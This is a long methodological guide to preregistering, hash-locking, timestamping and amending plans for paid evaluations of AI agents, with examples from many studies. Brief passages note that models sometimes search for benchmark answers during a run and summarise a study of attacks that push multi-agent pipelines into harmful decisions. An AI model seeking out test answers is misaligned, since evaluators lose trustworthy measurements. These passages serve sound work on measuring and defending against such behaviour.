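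Unannounced changes are harder to plan for. The International Network suggests first running a small set of items and comparing the results with published scores, which may reveal that a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. The evaluator could also repeat a few fixed prompts each day, but this would catch only large changes, because answers to the same prompt vary even within a day.

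### How large a difference can the batch detect?

The number of runs is the weakest part of this plan. If both configurations succeed about half the time, the variance of a single result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the standard error of the difference between two groups of *n* runs is

√(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*).

For *n* = 62 this is 0.09, or 9 percentage points. A test at the 5% level needs an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which is where the earlier figure of 18 points comes from. If the true difference were exactly 18 points, the observed one would fall short half the time. To clear the bar 80% of the time (the conventional target for statistical power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

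(1.96 + 0.84) × 9 ≈ 25 points.

In other words, if A completes 50% of tasks, B would have to complete about 75%. Turning the formula round gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference *d* with 80% power, which is *n* = 0.5 × (2.8/*d*)² per configuration. At $4 a run, halving the detectable difference quadruples the bill:

| True difference | Runs per configuration | Cost of the batch |
|---|---|---|
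| 25 points | 63 | $504 |
| 20 points | 99 | $792 |
| 15 points | 175 | $1,400 |
| 10 points | 393 | $3,144 |

The International Network recommends a power analysis where possible, balanced against cost, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. The evaluator should base the analysis on the smallest difference that would change a decision, rather than claim to expect a 25-point difference because that is what the budget can detect. If B costs more to operate and would be worth having only with a lead of 25 points or more, 124 runs are enough, but if a lead of 10 points would matter, the batch is too small.

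### If that is too coarse

Pairing is usually the best remedy, because it costs nothing extra. The evaluator gives the same 62 tasks to both configurations instead of splitting 124 tasks between them. Differences in difficulty between tasks then largely cancel out. If the correlation between A's and B's results on a task is *r*, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.3 would lower the detectable difference from 25 points to 21, and a correlation of 0.5 would lower it to 18. The plan would also need to change the main test to one designed for paired results.

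Pairing requires both agents to face the same task, which is sometimes impossible on live services. If A cancels an order, B can't cancel the same order. Some of our evaluator's tasks permanently change the test accounts in this way, so the example keeps the random split. An evaluator who can reset every task should probably use pairing instead.

On a fixed budget, running new tasks gives more precise results than running each task twice, as long as the evaluator has new tasks available. If 60% of the variance in results came from differences between tasks and the rest from chance differences between runs of the same task, two runs on each of 31 tasks per configuration would give a standard error of 11.4 points, compared with 9 points for one run on each of 62 tasks.

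A more detailed score, such as the share of steps completed correctly, can help if it measures something the evaluator cares about. Better statistical models can also help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested generalised linear mixed models, which can treat differences between tasks as a separate source of variation, on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases the mixed models quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. In our example, though, each task has only one result, so a statistical model can't separate a hard task from an unlucky run without outside information about difficulty, such as other agents' scores.

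The evaluator could also plan to buy more runs if they turn out to be cheap. At an average of $2 a run, $498 would pay for 249 runs, enough to detect a difference of about 18 points. The extension favors neither configuration if it depends only on the average cost across both and nobody looks at the scores. It requires a reserve of unused tasks, which our evaluator doesn't have.

Sometimes a significance test is the wrong standard. A company that has to choose between A and B, at the same price and with no strong reason to prefer either, could choose whichever completes more tasks. If B is truly 10 points better, the company will pick B about 87% of the time under this rule, even though a significance test would detect the difference only about 20% of the time. The company accepts that it will learn little about how much better B is. But it has to adopt the rule in advance, because switching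 to it after seeing a *p*-value of 0.07 would be choosing the rule to fit the result.

If none of these options works, the evaluator should narrow the claim or not run the paid batch. Our evaluator runs it with a narrower claim. The batch can detect a large difference between A and B, but it can't show that they are equally good, because the 95% interval will extend about 18 points either side of the observed difference. A result that isn't statistically significant will therefore count as inconclusive.

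### PREP-Eval's six phases

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, covers a whole evaluation and shows where the plan fits into it:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluators state the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success. They quantify the budget and write a contingency plan for each risk, such as a loss of funding or an inconclusive result.
2. **Evaluation design.** They choose and justify their methods and specify the analysis.
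3. **Project plan.** They write the plan, circulate it for comments and register it, publicly or privately.
4. **Data collection.** They set up the experiment, carry out optional pilots, document any changes and then collect the full data.
5. **Data analysis.** They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis, then check and refine it.
6. **Conclusions and review.** They write the final report, explain every deviation from the registered plan and file the report alongside it.

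The first phase suits work billed by usage because it makes evaluators think about cost and failure before they choose a benchmark. Evaluators can also register before the pilot if they file a second version after it. Carro and colleagues suggest a version control system for teams that expect to revise the plan several times.

PREP-Eval's fifth phase is too permissive for a confirmatory claim. Evaluators explore the data before they run the planned analysis, and they may then revise the analysis and define exclusion criteria, as long as they document the reasons. Documenting a change makes it visible but doesn't stop the results from influencing it. An evaluator using PREP-Eval for a comparison like ours should settle the exclusions in the second phase and run the planned analysis before exploring the data.

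Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol by applying it to five published studies and one hypothetical case, so it is too early to say whether teams that plan with it produce better evaluations. They advise against using it for very short timelines, purely exploratory work and routine evaluations with settled methods, and acknowledge that it may take more resources than other approaches. For a $500 comparison, the staff time needed to complete all of its task lists could easily cost more than the runs.

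### What other guidance requires

Vaccaro's template is the closest match to the plan above. Besides the fields already mentioned, it requires researchers who plan to test several prompts or models to list them all in advance and report them all afterwards. All researchers must also say whether and where they will share raw outputs and code, and confirm that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro designed the template for behavioural experiments, in which a model call costs pennies. The paper's description of it includes limits on tokens, time and retries, but no spending cap, no rules on what an agent may access or change, and no procedure for when a website changes or a model becomes unavailable. The evaluator has to add these for a live evaluation.

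Official and institutional guidance is less demanding. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for designing, implementing, running and documenting evaluations of general-purpose AI. According to Carro and colleagues, it recommends preregistration as a gold standard at the design stage but gives few details on how to do it. McCaslin and colleagues report that its checklist includes preregistering the analysis and specifying prompting techniques and compute budgets.

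McCaslin and colleagues' own standard applies to reports rather than plans. To meet its criterion at the minimum level, a developer must state what evidence could have changed its conclusions about a model's risk. For full credit, it must also state whether it had preregistered how it would interpret such evidence, either publicly or with a credible third party. As the criterion is worded, a developer that had not preregistered seems able to get full credit by saying so. The criterion also covers only the interpretation of results, so a preregistration could satisfy it without specifying how to handle retries and exclusions.

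The AI Security Institute describes its own practice and says that it isn't offering robust recommendations. Before starting work with a new model, its staff document, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report, including the headline statements they expect to make. They do this partly to save time, because the testing period before a release is short. Drafting the report early is a good habit for any evaluator, since someone who writes a sentence with a blank for the number will soon see whether the batch will produce it. The account mentions review by research directors and external advisers, but no public registry.

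The International Network's guide defines preregistration in almost the same words and calls it best practice, but only in its list of terms. Its steps for designing and running an evaluation don't include registration. Tests of agents are formally outside the guide's scope, although it says that its practices apply to many of them. The guide builds on a US government draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026.

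*Evaluation Cards* is stricter about timing and looks for a publicly verifiable plan that dates from before the developers built the evaluation or finished building it. By contrast, an evaluator could earn full credit on McCaslin and colleagues' criterion, and follow every step in the International Network's guide, without registering a plan. Internal approval of the kind the AI Security Institute describes can still improve a study, but outsiders can't compare the plan with the report unless the evaluator shares the plan and can prove its date.

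## How can others verify that the plan came first?

A date at the top of a plan is weak evidence, because the evaluator could have typed it at any time. Other people need a record that the evaluator couldn't easily have made after seeing the results. Evaluators usually combine a cryptographic hash of each file, a timestamp from an outside service and a launcher that stops if any file has changed. Together these can show that a plan existed by a certain time and that nobody has edited it since. It is much harder to prove that the evaluator hadn't already tried the experiment before writing the plan.

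### How a lock works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Most of the studies below use SHA-256, which produces a 64-character hash. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that SHA-256 belongs to a family of functions that US federal agencies may use for secure hashing. With SHA-256, the same file always produces the same hash, changing one comma produces a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

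Our evaluator could lock the comparison of A and B like this:

1. Collect every file that the batch depends on, including the plan, the task list, the configurations, the harness, the scorer, the analysis script and the launcher (the program that starts the runs).
2. Compute the hash of each file and write the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. Compute the hash of the manifest. This one string now covers all the files, because a change to any of them changes its line in the manifest and therefore the manifest's own hash.
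4. Send that string to an outside service that records it with the time, and wait for confirmation.
5. Start the batch through the launcher, which recomputes every hash and refuses to start if one differs from the manifest.
6. When the batch ends, hash the raw outputs before analysing them.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of agents that inherit outdated notes, followed nearly all of these steps. The manifests for its two extra experiments listed 17 and 19 files, including the program that ran them and the provider's list of models on that day. The team also locked the raw outputs, then ran the analysis script once. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) locked its plan, code, tasks and configurations but not its launchers. This may be a gap because a launcher may contain settings such as the number of retries.

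Any change to a file, even a harmless one, makes it fail a hash check. *ContextEcho* (2026) released 15 planning documents with their hashes, but replaced the author's name with a placeholder in the copies for anonymous review. Six of the 15 then failed the check, although nothing else in them had changed. Evaluators who expect anonymous review can avoid this by keeping names out of the files they lock.

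The launcher itself needs to be tested. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a script designed to block publication of any result without an earlier plan. Earlier versions of the paper listed a type of command as a trigger for the script, but the code never responded to it. Our evaluator can test the launcher by changing one character in a locked file and trying to start a run.

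A lock can't cover a hosted model, because the evaluator can hash the file that names the model but not the model itself. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* therefore saved the model name returned with each of its 3,000 responses. The names never changed, but for five of the models the name was only a general alias, so readers can't tell from it whether the model was the same one used in the original runs.

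### What each part proves

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file is identical to the one the evaluator hashed | When the evaluator hashed it |
| Outside timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | Whether the evaluator had already made runs |
| Launcher check | The runs used the locked files, if the reader trusts the launcher and its logs | Whether the evaluator made other runs without the launcher |
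| Provider's record of a response | When that response was made | Responses that the evaluator doesn't disclose |

Suppose our evaluator runs the whole batch on Monday, sees that B is ahead, and on Tuesday writes and timestamps a plan that predicts a win for B. Every hash will match and the timestamp will be genuine, even though the plan came after the results. The evaluator can then claim that Monday's runs took place on Wednesday, or repeat the batch and hope for the same result.

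The provider's records make it harder to pass off old runs as new. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (Panossian, 2026) used 320 requests to have two models turn written theories into programs. Panossian then fetched every response from the provider again and released the copies, which include the time the provider created each response. Readers can compare those times with the plan's timestamp.

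Undisclosed rehearsals are harder to rule out. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) tries to rule them out with session logs. The first session about either of its benchmarks began nine minutes after the first planning document, and all 1,504 earlier sessions in its table came before that document. This detail is useful, but the logs come from the researchers' own tools and the file times from their own computer. The study presents its table of file times as a record, not as proof.

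Metered runs give some protection against secret rehearsals. Rehearsing our evaluator's batch could cost up to $496, and the provider's invoices would show the extra spending unless the evaluator used a second account. A rehearsal of ten tasks would be cheap and much easier to hide.

An evaluator can also make rehearsals less useful by randomizing part of the design after locking the plan. Panossian sealed the plan on August 4, 2026, and then took 16 random bits from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public service that regularly publishes new random numbers. For each of 16 matched pairs, one bit decided which half received which of two formats. When the plan was sealed, nobody could have known which of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible assignments would be used.

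Our evaluator could do the same by naming a future beacon number in the plan, with a rule for using it to split the 124 tasks, instead of attaching a finished draw. This would prevent the evaluator from repeating the draw until it favoured B. The evaluator could still run all 124 tasks with both configurations beforehand, though that would cost about $992 at $4 a run.

Thomas and colleagues propose registering a study before the model to be tested exists. This is the only method here that rules out earlier runs on that model. It works only if the plan's rule for choosing the model is precise enough for an outsider to tell which new release qualifies.

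### Who controls the date?

| Record | Source of the date | How easily the evaluator could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| File on the evaluator's computer | The computer's clock | Very easily |
| Private code repository | The computer's clock | Very easily, and outsiders have no earlier copy to compare |
| Public code repository | The computer's clock for each saved version, the hosting company for the upload | Easily for the saved version, but not for the company's record of the upload |
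| Public registry, such as OSF | The registry's server | Only with the registry's help |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock | Only with the authority's help or its signing key |
| OpenTimestamps | A block in the Bitcoin blockchain | Practically impossible once the block is established |

Code repositories are the most likely to mislead. Git, the standard software for them, takes the date of each saved version (a commit) from the user's computer, and the user can set it to anything. Each commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, its date and the previous commit's identifier, so altering an old commit changes its identifier and every later one. But outsiders can detect the alteration only if they already have one of the identifiers it replaced.

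A git date on a plan is only as reliable as the evidence that somebody else held a copy at the time, so *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* goes too far in calling the date on its plans an "immutable mark". The more careful *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the time of its lock to the second but acknowledges that only a private repository records it. Readers can still use its published hash to check that a copy of the plan is the right one.

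A timestamp authority can confirm that the plan existed by a certain time. Under an internet standard called RFC 3161, the evaluator sends the authority a hash of the plan, and the authority returns a signed statement containing the hash and the current time. Anyone can check the signature later. The authority never sees the plan, so this also works for confidential studies.

OpenTimestamps is an alternative that doesn't depend on a single authority. It combines many people's hashes and records the result in a Bitcoin block, which shows that the file existed by the time of that block. The disadvantage is that the block takes time to arrive. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), the blocks for three steps of the study came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. According to the researchers' own logs, the plans came first, but the block times can't confirm this.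 Before starting the batch, our evaluator should wait for the block or get a signed timestamp as well.

Automatic timestamp checks can also make a study break its own plan. In Panossian's study, a program verified the stored timestamps before each calculation, and three of these checks timed out. Repeating the three calculations broke a registered rule that allowed only one attempt, even though no data were missing or wrong. It is safer to verify the timestamps once, before the batch, or to state in the plan that the check can be retried.

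Registries, unlike timestamp services, let other people find the plan. An evaluator who dislikes the result can throw away a private timestamp, and nobody will know that the study existed. Our evaluator should therefore register the plan and also timestamp the manifest's hash, which takes little extra work.

### SlowLab's lock

*SlowLab*, mentioned earlier for its spending limits, tests agents that manage a simulated greenhouse for a year. The main study covered 48 simulated sites, three low-cost language models and a conventional optimisation program for comparison. The team locked 167 files before the study began. The launcher would not start unless the hash of every file matched, and it also checked the prompts, method versions, model and provider names, and computing environment.

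The team used its limits with the providers to cap total spending on model calls at $30, and spent $18.70. A later audit of all 21,134 calls found that the planned model and provider had answered each one, and that the recorded spending matched the total recalculated from individual calls.

The main weakness is that the first lock left out the preregistration documents, so the launcher would still have started if somebody had edited the hypotheses after the lock. The team later recorded the documents' hashes from a commit it had pushed to a repository before the run. This is reasonable evidence if the repository's host can confirm when the team pushed the commit, but readers have to rely on the host's records instead of the lock. Including the documents in the first lock would have avoided the problem.

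The team locked the analysis code later, while the agents were still running but before any official score existed, so nobody could have fitted the code to the scores.

Locking code also locks in any mistakes it contains. For example, SlowLab's locked code passed some inputs to a prediction tool in the wrong order, and every hash still matched. The team found the error after the first part of the study and reran the affected work under new locks.

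### A lock that came late

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) had better evidence for the date of its plan. The study trained a small model to use simulated office tools that sometimes failed, and tested whether the model learned more when the attempts being compared all faced the same failures than when each faced its own. Sakib locked the plan on September 8, 2026, and had two RFC 3161 authorities timestamp its hash, but one of the runs had already finished by the time the plan was locked.

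By then, one of the 14 training runs was complete, and Sakib knew its results. Sakib disclosed this in the frozen plan and kept the run in the main analysis. The paper says that the decision rules were fixed before that run finished. That may well be true, but the timestamps show only that the rules existed by September 8.

The early run changes the outcome of one prediction in the plan. For that prediction to pass, paired training had to lead in all three pairs of runs on a test of recovery from failures, by an average of at least five percentage points. The leads were 7.3, 1.6 and 7.3 points, averaging 5.4, so it passed. Without the pair that includes the early run, the average is about 4.5 and the prediction fails. The study's main prediction about learning under tool failures fails with or without that pair, because one of the other pairs went slightly in the wrong direction.

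Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, handled a similar problem more cautiously. Serval tested whether a model makes more errors in recognising repeated records late in a 400-step task, but committed to the test after seeing results from three of the 20 random seeds. Serval reran the analysis on the other 17 seeds, where errors still rose from 0.0022 to 0.012 per step, and repeated the experiment on a second machine, but still declined to call the test preregistered. Reporting the result without the early data takes little work and would have helped Sakib's readers.

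### A lock that was never finished

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, wrote down their hypotheses and pass marks before measuring anything, and saved them in version control. Their registration document also called for a formal freeze tied to a commit hash. They hadn't completed the freeze when they ran the pilot, so they describe the results as exploratory.

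Park and Choi studied an agent that repeatedly edited a sign-up page to attract more simulated customers. They counted how often different evaluators accepted an edit that didn't increase sign-ups. The draft plan defined a failure as an accepted edit that left sign-ups exactly unchanged, but the paper also includes edits that reduced them. By the paper's definition, 56% of accepted edits were failures when the agent judged its own work, and 44% when a stronger model judged it. By the draft's definition, both figures are zero and the main hypothesis can't be decided.

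The new definition is more sensible, since accepting a harmful edit is worse than accepting a useless one. Park and Choi disclose the change and give the results under both definitions. But the change decided the main result, and without a completed lock, readers can't verify when they made it. "Exploratory" is the right label, although the abstract still describes one hypothesis as preregistered and rejected.

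### Keeping the plan secret

A public plan that includes the tasks and the scorer can spoil the test, because an agent with web access might find them during a run and learn what counts as success. The plan might also enter the training data of later models. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an agent reading the plan for its own evaluation, but models sometimes search for benchmark answers. For our evaluator, web search is the more immediate risk, because A and B use existing models and the batch lasts only three days. Training data would matter more to anyone who reused the 124 tasks a year later.

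Researchers can publish only the plan's hash before the batch and the text afterwards. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long document, but once the text is public, anyone can hash it and compare the two hashes. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of methods for finding anomalies in networks, did this through the registry OSF. It registered hashes of its files at four points between October 13 and 16, 2026, and kept the registrations private until the paper appeared. It then released a byte-for-byte copy of the original plan, which readers can check against the first registration. The evidence for the timing of changes between those points is weaker, because their exact times come from a private repository.

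A hash alone doesn't hide a short secret. If our evaluator published the hash of a six-digit random seed, anyone could hash all million possibilities and find the match almost instantly. To prevent this, the evaluator can add a long random string, called a salt, to the seed before hashing it, and reveal both later. SlowLab published salted hashes of the seeds that generate its test sites, and still keeps the seeds secret so that future agents can't see the sites in advance.

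Hiding the text makes cheating easier, though. An evaluator could register separate hashes for a plan that predicts a win for A and one that predicts a win for B, then reveal whichever turned out to be right. Or the evaluator could never reveal a plan that failed. A public entry with the evaluator's name, the question and a date for releasing the text makes both harder. The evaluator usually needs to hide only the tasks, the scorer and anything else that gives away answers, and can publish the hypothesis, the number of runs and the statistical test.

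Once the batch begins, the model's provider can see even a sealed task, because the harness sends the prompts to the provider's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that addresses this. Outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without showing Google their prompts or seeing the model's weights. One set of prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed.

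The model and the prompts were brought together inside a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. According to *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), the enclave produces a signed list of hashes of the software it is running. Each side is supposed to release its data only if every hash matches the expected value. The launcher's check is similar, but an outside party can carry out this one without relying on the evaluator's own software.

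The pilot wasn't fully independent, because some of Google's code remained closed to inspection and Google's own services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. The method also protects the test questions but doesn't show when the evaluator wrote the plan, so the evaluator would still need a timestamp. Our evaluator couldn't use the method for A and B anyway, because it needs the provider's cooperation and the agents have to send requests to outside websites.

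## When may the plan change before the affected results are seen?

A locked plan can still change, for example when a provider withdraws a model, code crashes, or evaluators notice a mistake they missed in the draft. How far readers can trust an amendment depends mainly on what the evaluator knew when writing it.

| When the evaluator amends | What protects the result | How bias can still get in |
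|---|---|---|
| Before any run of the batch | No result exists that could influence the change | Through pilot runs, or through other data such as human ratings |
| After some runs, before anyone reads their outcomes | Nobody knows which change would help | Through logs, costs and error counts that give outcomes away |
| After earlier results are known, before new runs | The new runs can still contradict the prediction | Through the choice of new questions, models and sample sizes |

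PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews research plans before the results are known, uses a finer scale for how much of the data the researchers have seen. At Level 6 the data don't exist yet. At Level 5 the researchers can prove that they haven't accessed the data, and at Level 4 they say so without proof. At Level 3 they have access but haven't looked. At Level 2 they have seen some of the data but not the key variables, and at Level 1 they have seen those variables but haven't run the planned analysis. Levels 1 and 2 usually require extra safeguards, such as a stricter statistical threshold or an analyst who doesn't know which group is which.

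An amendment made before any model is run can still respond to other results, such as those from an audit of the test materials. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the team amended its plan after people had done such an audit but before any model saw a test item. The plan set a 95% pass mark for each of two instrument checks. The audit found 57% and 70%, and the team replaced the pass marks with a promise to report the figures. No model's performance could have prompted this change, so the comparison between models is still protected, but the checks no longer guarantee that the test works.

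Once runs exist, it is easy to see results by accident. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) labels a change "before data" if nobody had yet read any confirmatory verdict from the affected datasets. This definition is sensible as long as nobody has seen the results another way. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), a researcher twice saw a result at the end of a log file while trying to repair a stalled program. Our evaluator's plan counts runs that hit their limit as failures, so a log showing that B hit its limit in 12 of its first 20 runs would reveal that B's success rate in those runs was at most 40%. During the batch, the screen should show only combined totals for A and B.

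### Amendments before the first run

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find faults in 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models. They committed the plan, the judging rules, the models and the answer key on November 9, 2026, then reviewed everything and amended seven points on November 16. According to their private repository, the first run started five seconds after they saved the amendments.

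One amendment fixed a leak in the agent's calculator, whose error messages had exposed the layer of code that added the flaw. Other amendments changed the test. One planted flaw reversed the effect of a risk factor that turned out to have almost no effect in the original model, so Liu and Yang set a minimum effect and drew a different factor. They also improved the conventional audit program they were comparing with the agent, because it had found no planted subgroups in a simulation.

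The agent's results couldn't have influenced these changes, but the changes still affected how hard the test was. GPT-6 Astra was run three times on each flawed model and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the weakest reversal. It would probably have missed the near-zero reversal too, which would have lowered the count to 66 at worst. The improved audit program found all 24 flaws.

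The review missed that the judging program lacked two calculations the plan called for, and Liu and Yang added them after the main results. Running the whole analysis on made-up replies before the lock would probably have shown that they were missing.

Some faults make the planned result impossible. In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked a language model to design payment rules for a simulated market. Each of 20 workers had to receive at least 3 units, or 60 in total, but the plan set the budget at 50, so no rule could meet both conditions. Readers might have concluded from the failure that language models can't design markets. A trial run exposed the problem before any data existed, and the team raised the budget to 100. They acknowledge that they chose the new figure by judgement, because the plan didn't specify how to choose a replacement.

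### Qian's agent economies

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports two experiments with Claude Opus 4.8. Qian amended a plan three times and knew more each time.

In Experiment A, each agent receives a clue about a hidden state of the world and bets on it in a shared pool. Qian predicted that the difference between two agents' wealth growth rates would equal the difference in how much information their stated beliefs contain. The plan allowed an error of 0.05 nats (a nat is a unit of information, and one bit is about 0.69 nats). In Experiment B, 20 agents choose among 16 positions. A reward draws them towards one position and a bonus draws them towards another. Qian wanted to know whether the group responds smoothly when the two payments change.

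Two earlier attempts at Experiment B with a much smaller model had given no usable answer. Qian therefore began with an instrument check, which tested whether the agents responded to the payments at all and used their clues. In a funding proposal on Manifund, Qian expected this check to cost about $14 and promised to stop if the agents failed it. They passed, and the check cost $8.76. The whole study had a hard cap of $160, which the software checked before every call. The final bill was $138.76, including the instrument check. Qian ran Experiment A first so that running out of money would leave one complete experiment instead of two unfinished ones.

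The first amendment came before any run, including the instrument check. The provider rejected the temperature setting, so Qian left it out.

The second change came after the check but before either experiment, and it corrected two contradictions in the plan. One test used a pair of clues that are useless separately but give the answer together. The plan was to give each agent one clue and multiply their beliefs, but multiplying two uninformative beliefs gives another uninformative belief, so the test would have failed however well the agents reasoned. Qian decided to show both clues to one agent instead. The other contradiction was that a market was supposed to rank agents by how much they knew, although they all knew the same amount.

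The third amendment followed a first pass through Experiment A. In the market, only 36% of the bets were readable, because agents used up their 600 tokens on reasoning before stating a bet. The software replaced each unreadable bet with an even bet on every outcome, and these replacements caused the changes in wealth. A separate prompt told an agent that it did not see a clue and then showed it the clue. Qian corrected the prompt, asked agents to state their answer first, raised the limit to 900 tokens and allowed one retry for formatting.

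Qian then reran only the market and three of the five arrangements of clues. The other two arrangements had passed their checks, so Qian kept their data regardless of the results. If evaluators could also rerun clean data, they could rerun any test whose results disappointed them. Every market bet in the rerun was readable.

### Was the third amendment blind?

Qian describes all three amendments as blind, but according to Qian's own table of commits, the third was blind only to the rerun. By then Qian had audited the first-pass replies and knew how wealth had moved in the market. Someone who has seen one set of results can guess what a repeat will show, and might look harder for faults in the parts that went badly.

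Several things limit this risk. The plan had already fixed how many readable replies each arrangement of clues needed, which left less room to choose what to repeat. The market's pass mark of 90% appeared only in the amendment, but 36% would fail almost any reasonable standard, and a reader can spot the contradiction in the prompt without knowing the results. In the rerun, one of Qian's supporting predictions also failed, that agents with identical clues would end up equally rich.

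The main weakness is that the central prediction passed only narrowly. Its largest error was 0.0457 nats, against a limit of 0.05, and came from one of the arrangements that Qian reran. A slightly larger error there would have made the prediction fail. The paper doesn't give the first-pass error for that arrangement, though the public record of replies should let a reader calculate it. Experiment A is therefore a preregistered rerun with a known first attempt, which is weaker evidence than an untouched first attempt.

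Experiment B does not have this problem, because Qian wrote the third amendment before any of the experiment's calls. The agents clustered so tightly that none of the nine conditions had the spread the plan required, so the experiment did not answer the original question.

### A plan that reached version 1.11

*Signed but Not Safe* tested whether a user's requirements survive when one agent passes them to others, comparing ordinary messages with a digitally signed list of requirements. The researchers wrote only versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 of the plan before calling any model. They wrote version 1.3 after a failed pilot, and versions 1.4 to 1.11 after they knew the results for the first model, Qwen3-8B. They froze each version before the runs or analysis it governed. Whether a test is still confirmatory therefore depends on when they specified that particular test.

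| Test | What the team already knew | Reasonable label |
|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses, Qwen3-8B | The pilot | Confirmatory |
| Same hypotheses, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b | Results for Qwen3-8B | Preregistered replication |
| New attack before signing, Qwen3-8B | The baseline without the attack | Preregistered follow-up, half of it already known |
| Same attack, gemma-4-12b | Results for other models | Confirmatory for this model |
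| New filter applied to stored runs | The results of those runs | Exploratory |

The pilot change doesn't undermine the main hypotheses. Qwen3-8B had wrapped valid replies in an extra label that the software couldn't read, and version 1.3 changed the software to accept the label in every condition. The pilot tasks were separate from the main ones. In the main runs, signed lists reduced how often an attacked run ended in a decision that violated a requirement, from 69.4% to 9.0%.

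The replications also deserve some weight because they tested the original hypotheses on models the team had not yet tried on these tasks. But the team ran no pilot for either replication. gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list in 8 of 36 tasks, and three of those failures were due to another formatting quirk. This time the team did not change the rule for reading replies, because it had already seen the results. An amendment that adds a model should also add a short pilot.

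The test of the attack before signing is cleaner for gemma-4-12b than for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, harmful decisions rose from 14.6% without the attack to 37.5% with it, but the 14.6% came from runs the team had already analysed. If that figure was low by chance, the comparison overstates the attack's effect. For gemma-4-12b, the team registered the attack before seeing either figure, and the rate rose from 16.7% to 97.2%.

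Version 1.11 applied a filter to stored runs, without new model calls. The filter blocked every harmful decision caused by the attack, but part of its word list came from the attack texts, and the team acknowledges that the evaluation isn't blind. The evaluation would be Level 1 at best on the scale used by PCI Registered Reports. Freezing the filter did prevent the team from repeatedly adjusting it until it worked on those runs.

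### Common events in a metered batch

Evaluators can write rules for most interruptions before they happen. For the comparison of A and B, while nobody has seen the success rates, they could be:

| Event | Remaining runs | Runs already made |
|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | Pause after several failed requests in a row, then continue with the next scheduled run | Keep finished runs, and count interrupted ones as failures |
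| Changed price | Calculate the $12 run limit at the locked prices, and the $498 batch limit at actual prices | Keep |
| Withdrawn model | Stop | Keep and analyse |
| Exhausted budget | Stop at the preset point | Keep and analyse |
| Wrong setting | Correct it by amendment, and repeat the affected runs if the money and tasks allow | Set aside every affected run, whatever its outcome |

Whether an outage should count as a failure is debatable. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) first counted 30 runs that ended in connection errors as failures, then adopted a rule that such runs are repeated and never counted. By contrast, *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) keeps runs that its own software broke in the record under a separate label and doesn't silently repeat them. It makes sense to repeat such runs when measuring what an agent can do, and to count them as failures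 when measuring how reliable the service is.

An outage can also look like an agent's own mistake. When a vision service went offline in the robot study, the agent reported that vision was down, and the grader marked the agent as having failed. The team now treats any run with that connection error as inconclusive, even if the agent succeeded. Excluding only the failed runs would bias the results toward success.

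Price changes affect the results only if a limit is in dollars. After an 80% price cut, a $12 limit allows five times as many tokens, so if only B's price fell, B could work much longer on each task. Qian avoided this kind of problem by calculating costs at prices written into the plan.

If a provider withdraws a model during a study, the runs already finished with that model are still usable. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a provider restricted access to one model partway through the study. The team kept the data from before the restriction, did not substitute another model, and reported the affected result with and without the restricted model.

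If an evaluator lacks the budget for the main test from the start, they can move it to something they can afford to run. Nabi and colleagues had reserved their confirmatory test for a large cloud model but had no budget for it. They used a dated amendment to move the test to a new set of tasks before any model had run on that set.

Researchers can often detect a wrong setting without looking at scores. In one campaign by Zhu and Zhang, an instruction to switch off a model's extended reasoning never reached the provider. All 100 replies hit the length limit and none contained a usable answer. Zhu and Zhang permanently excluded those calls, fixed the fault and froze the plan again. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) registered a rule that excluded any run where the provider's reply reported a different reasoning level from the one requested. Both decisions depend on the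 settings, so they can't favour a preferred result.

### Resume, rerun or discard

The evaluator should resume a batch if the fault left the finished runs intact, and should give readers a way to check this. Another study by Chen and colleagues crashed after 37 finished pairs of scheduling problems. The locked plan said to redraw any unsolvable problem, but the code did this only for training problems. The team extended the redraw to test problems, kept the 37 pairs, and provided a program that confirms every test problem in those pairs was solvable.

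Such a check is possible for a crash but usually not for a fault in the measurement itself, because the recorded numbers are then wrong by an amount that can't be worked out from them.

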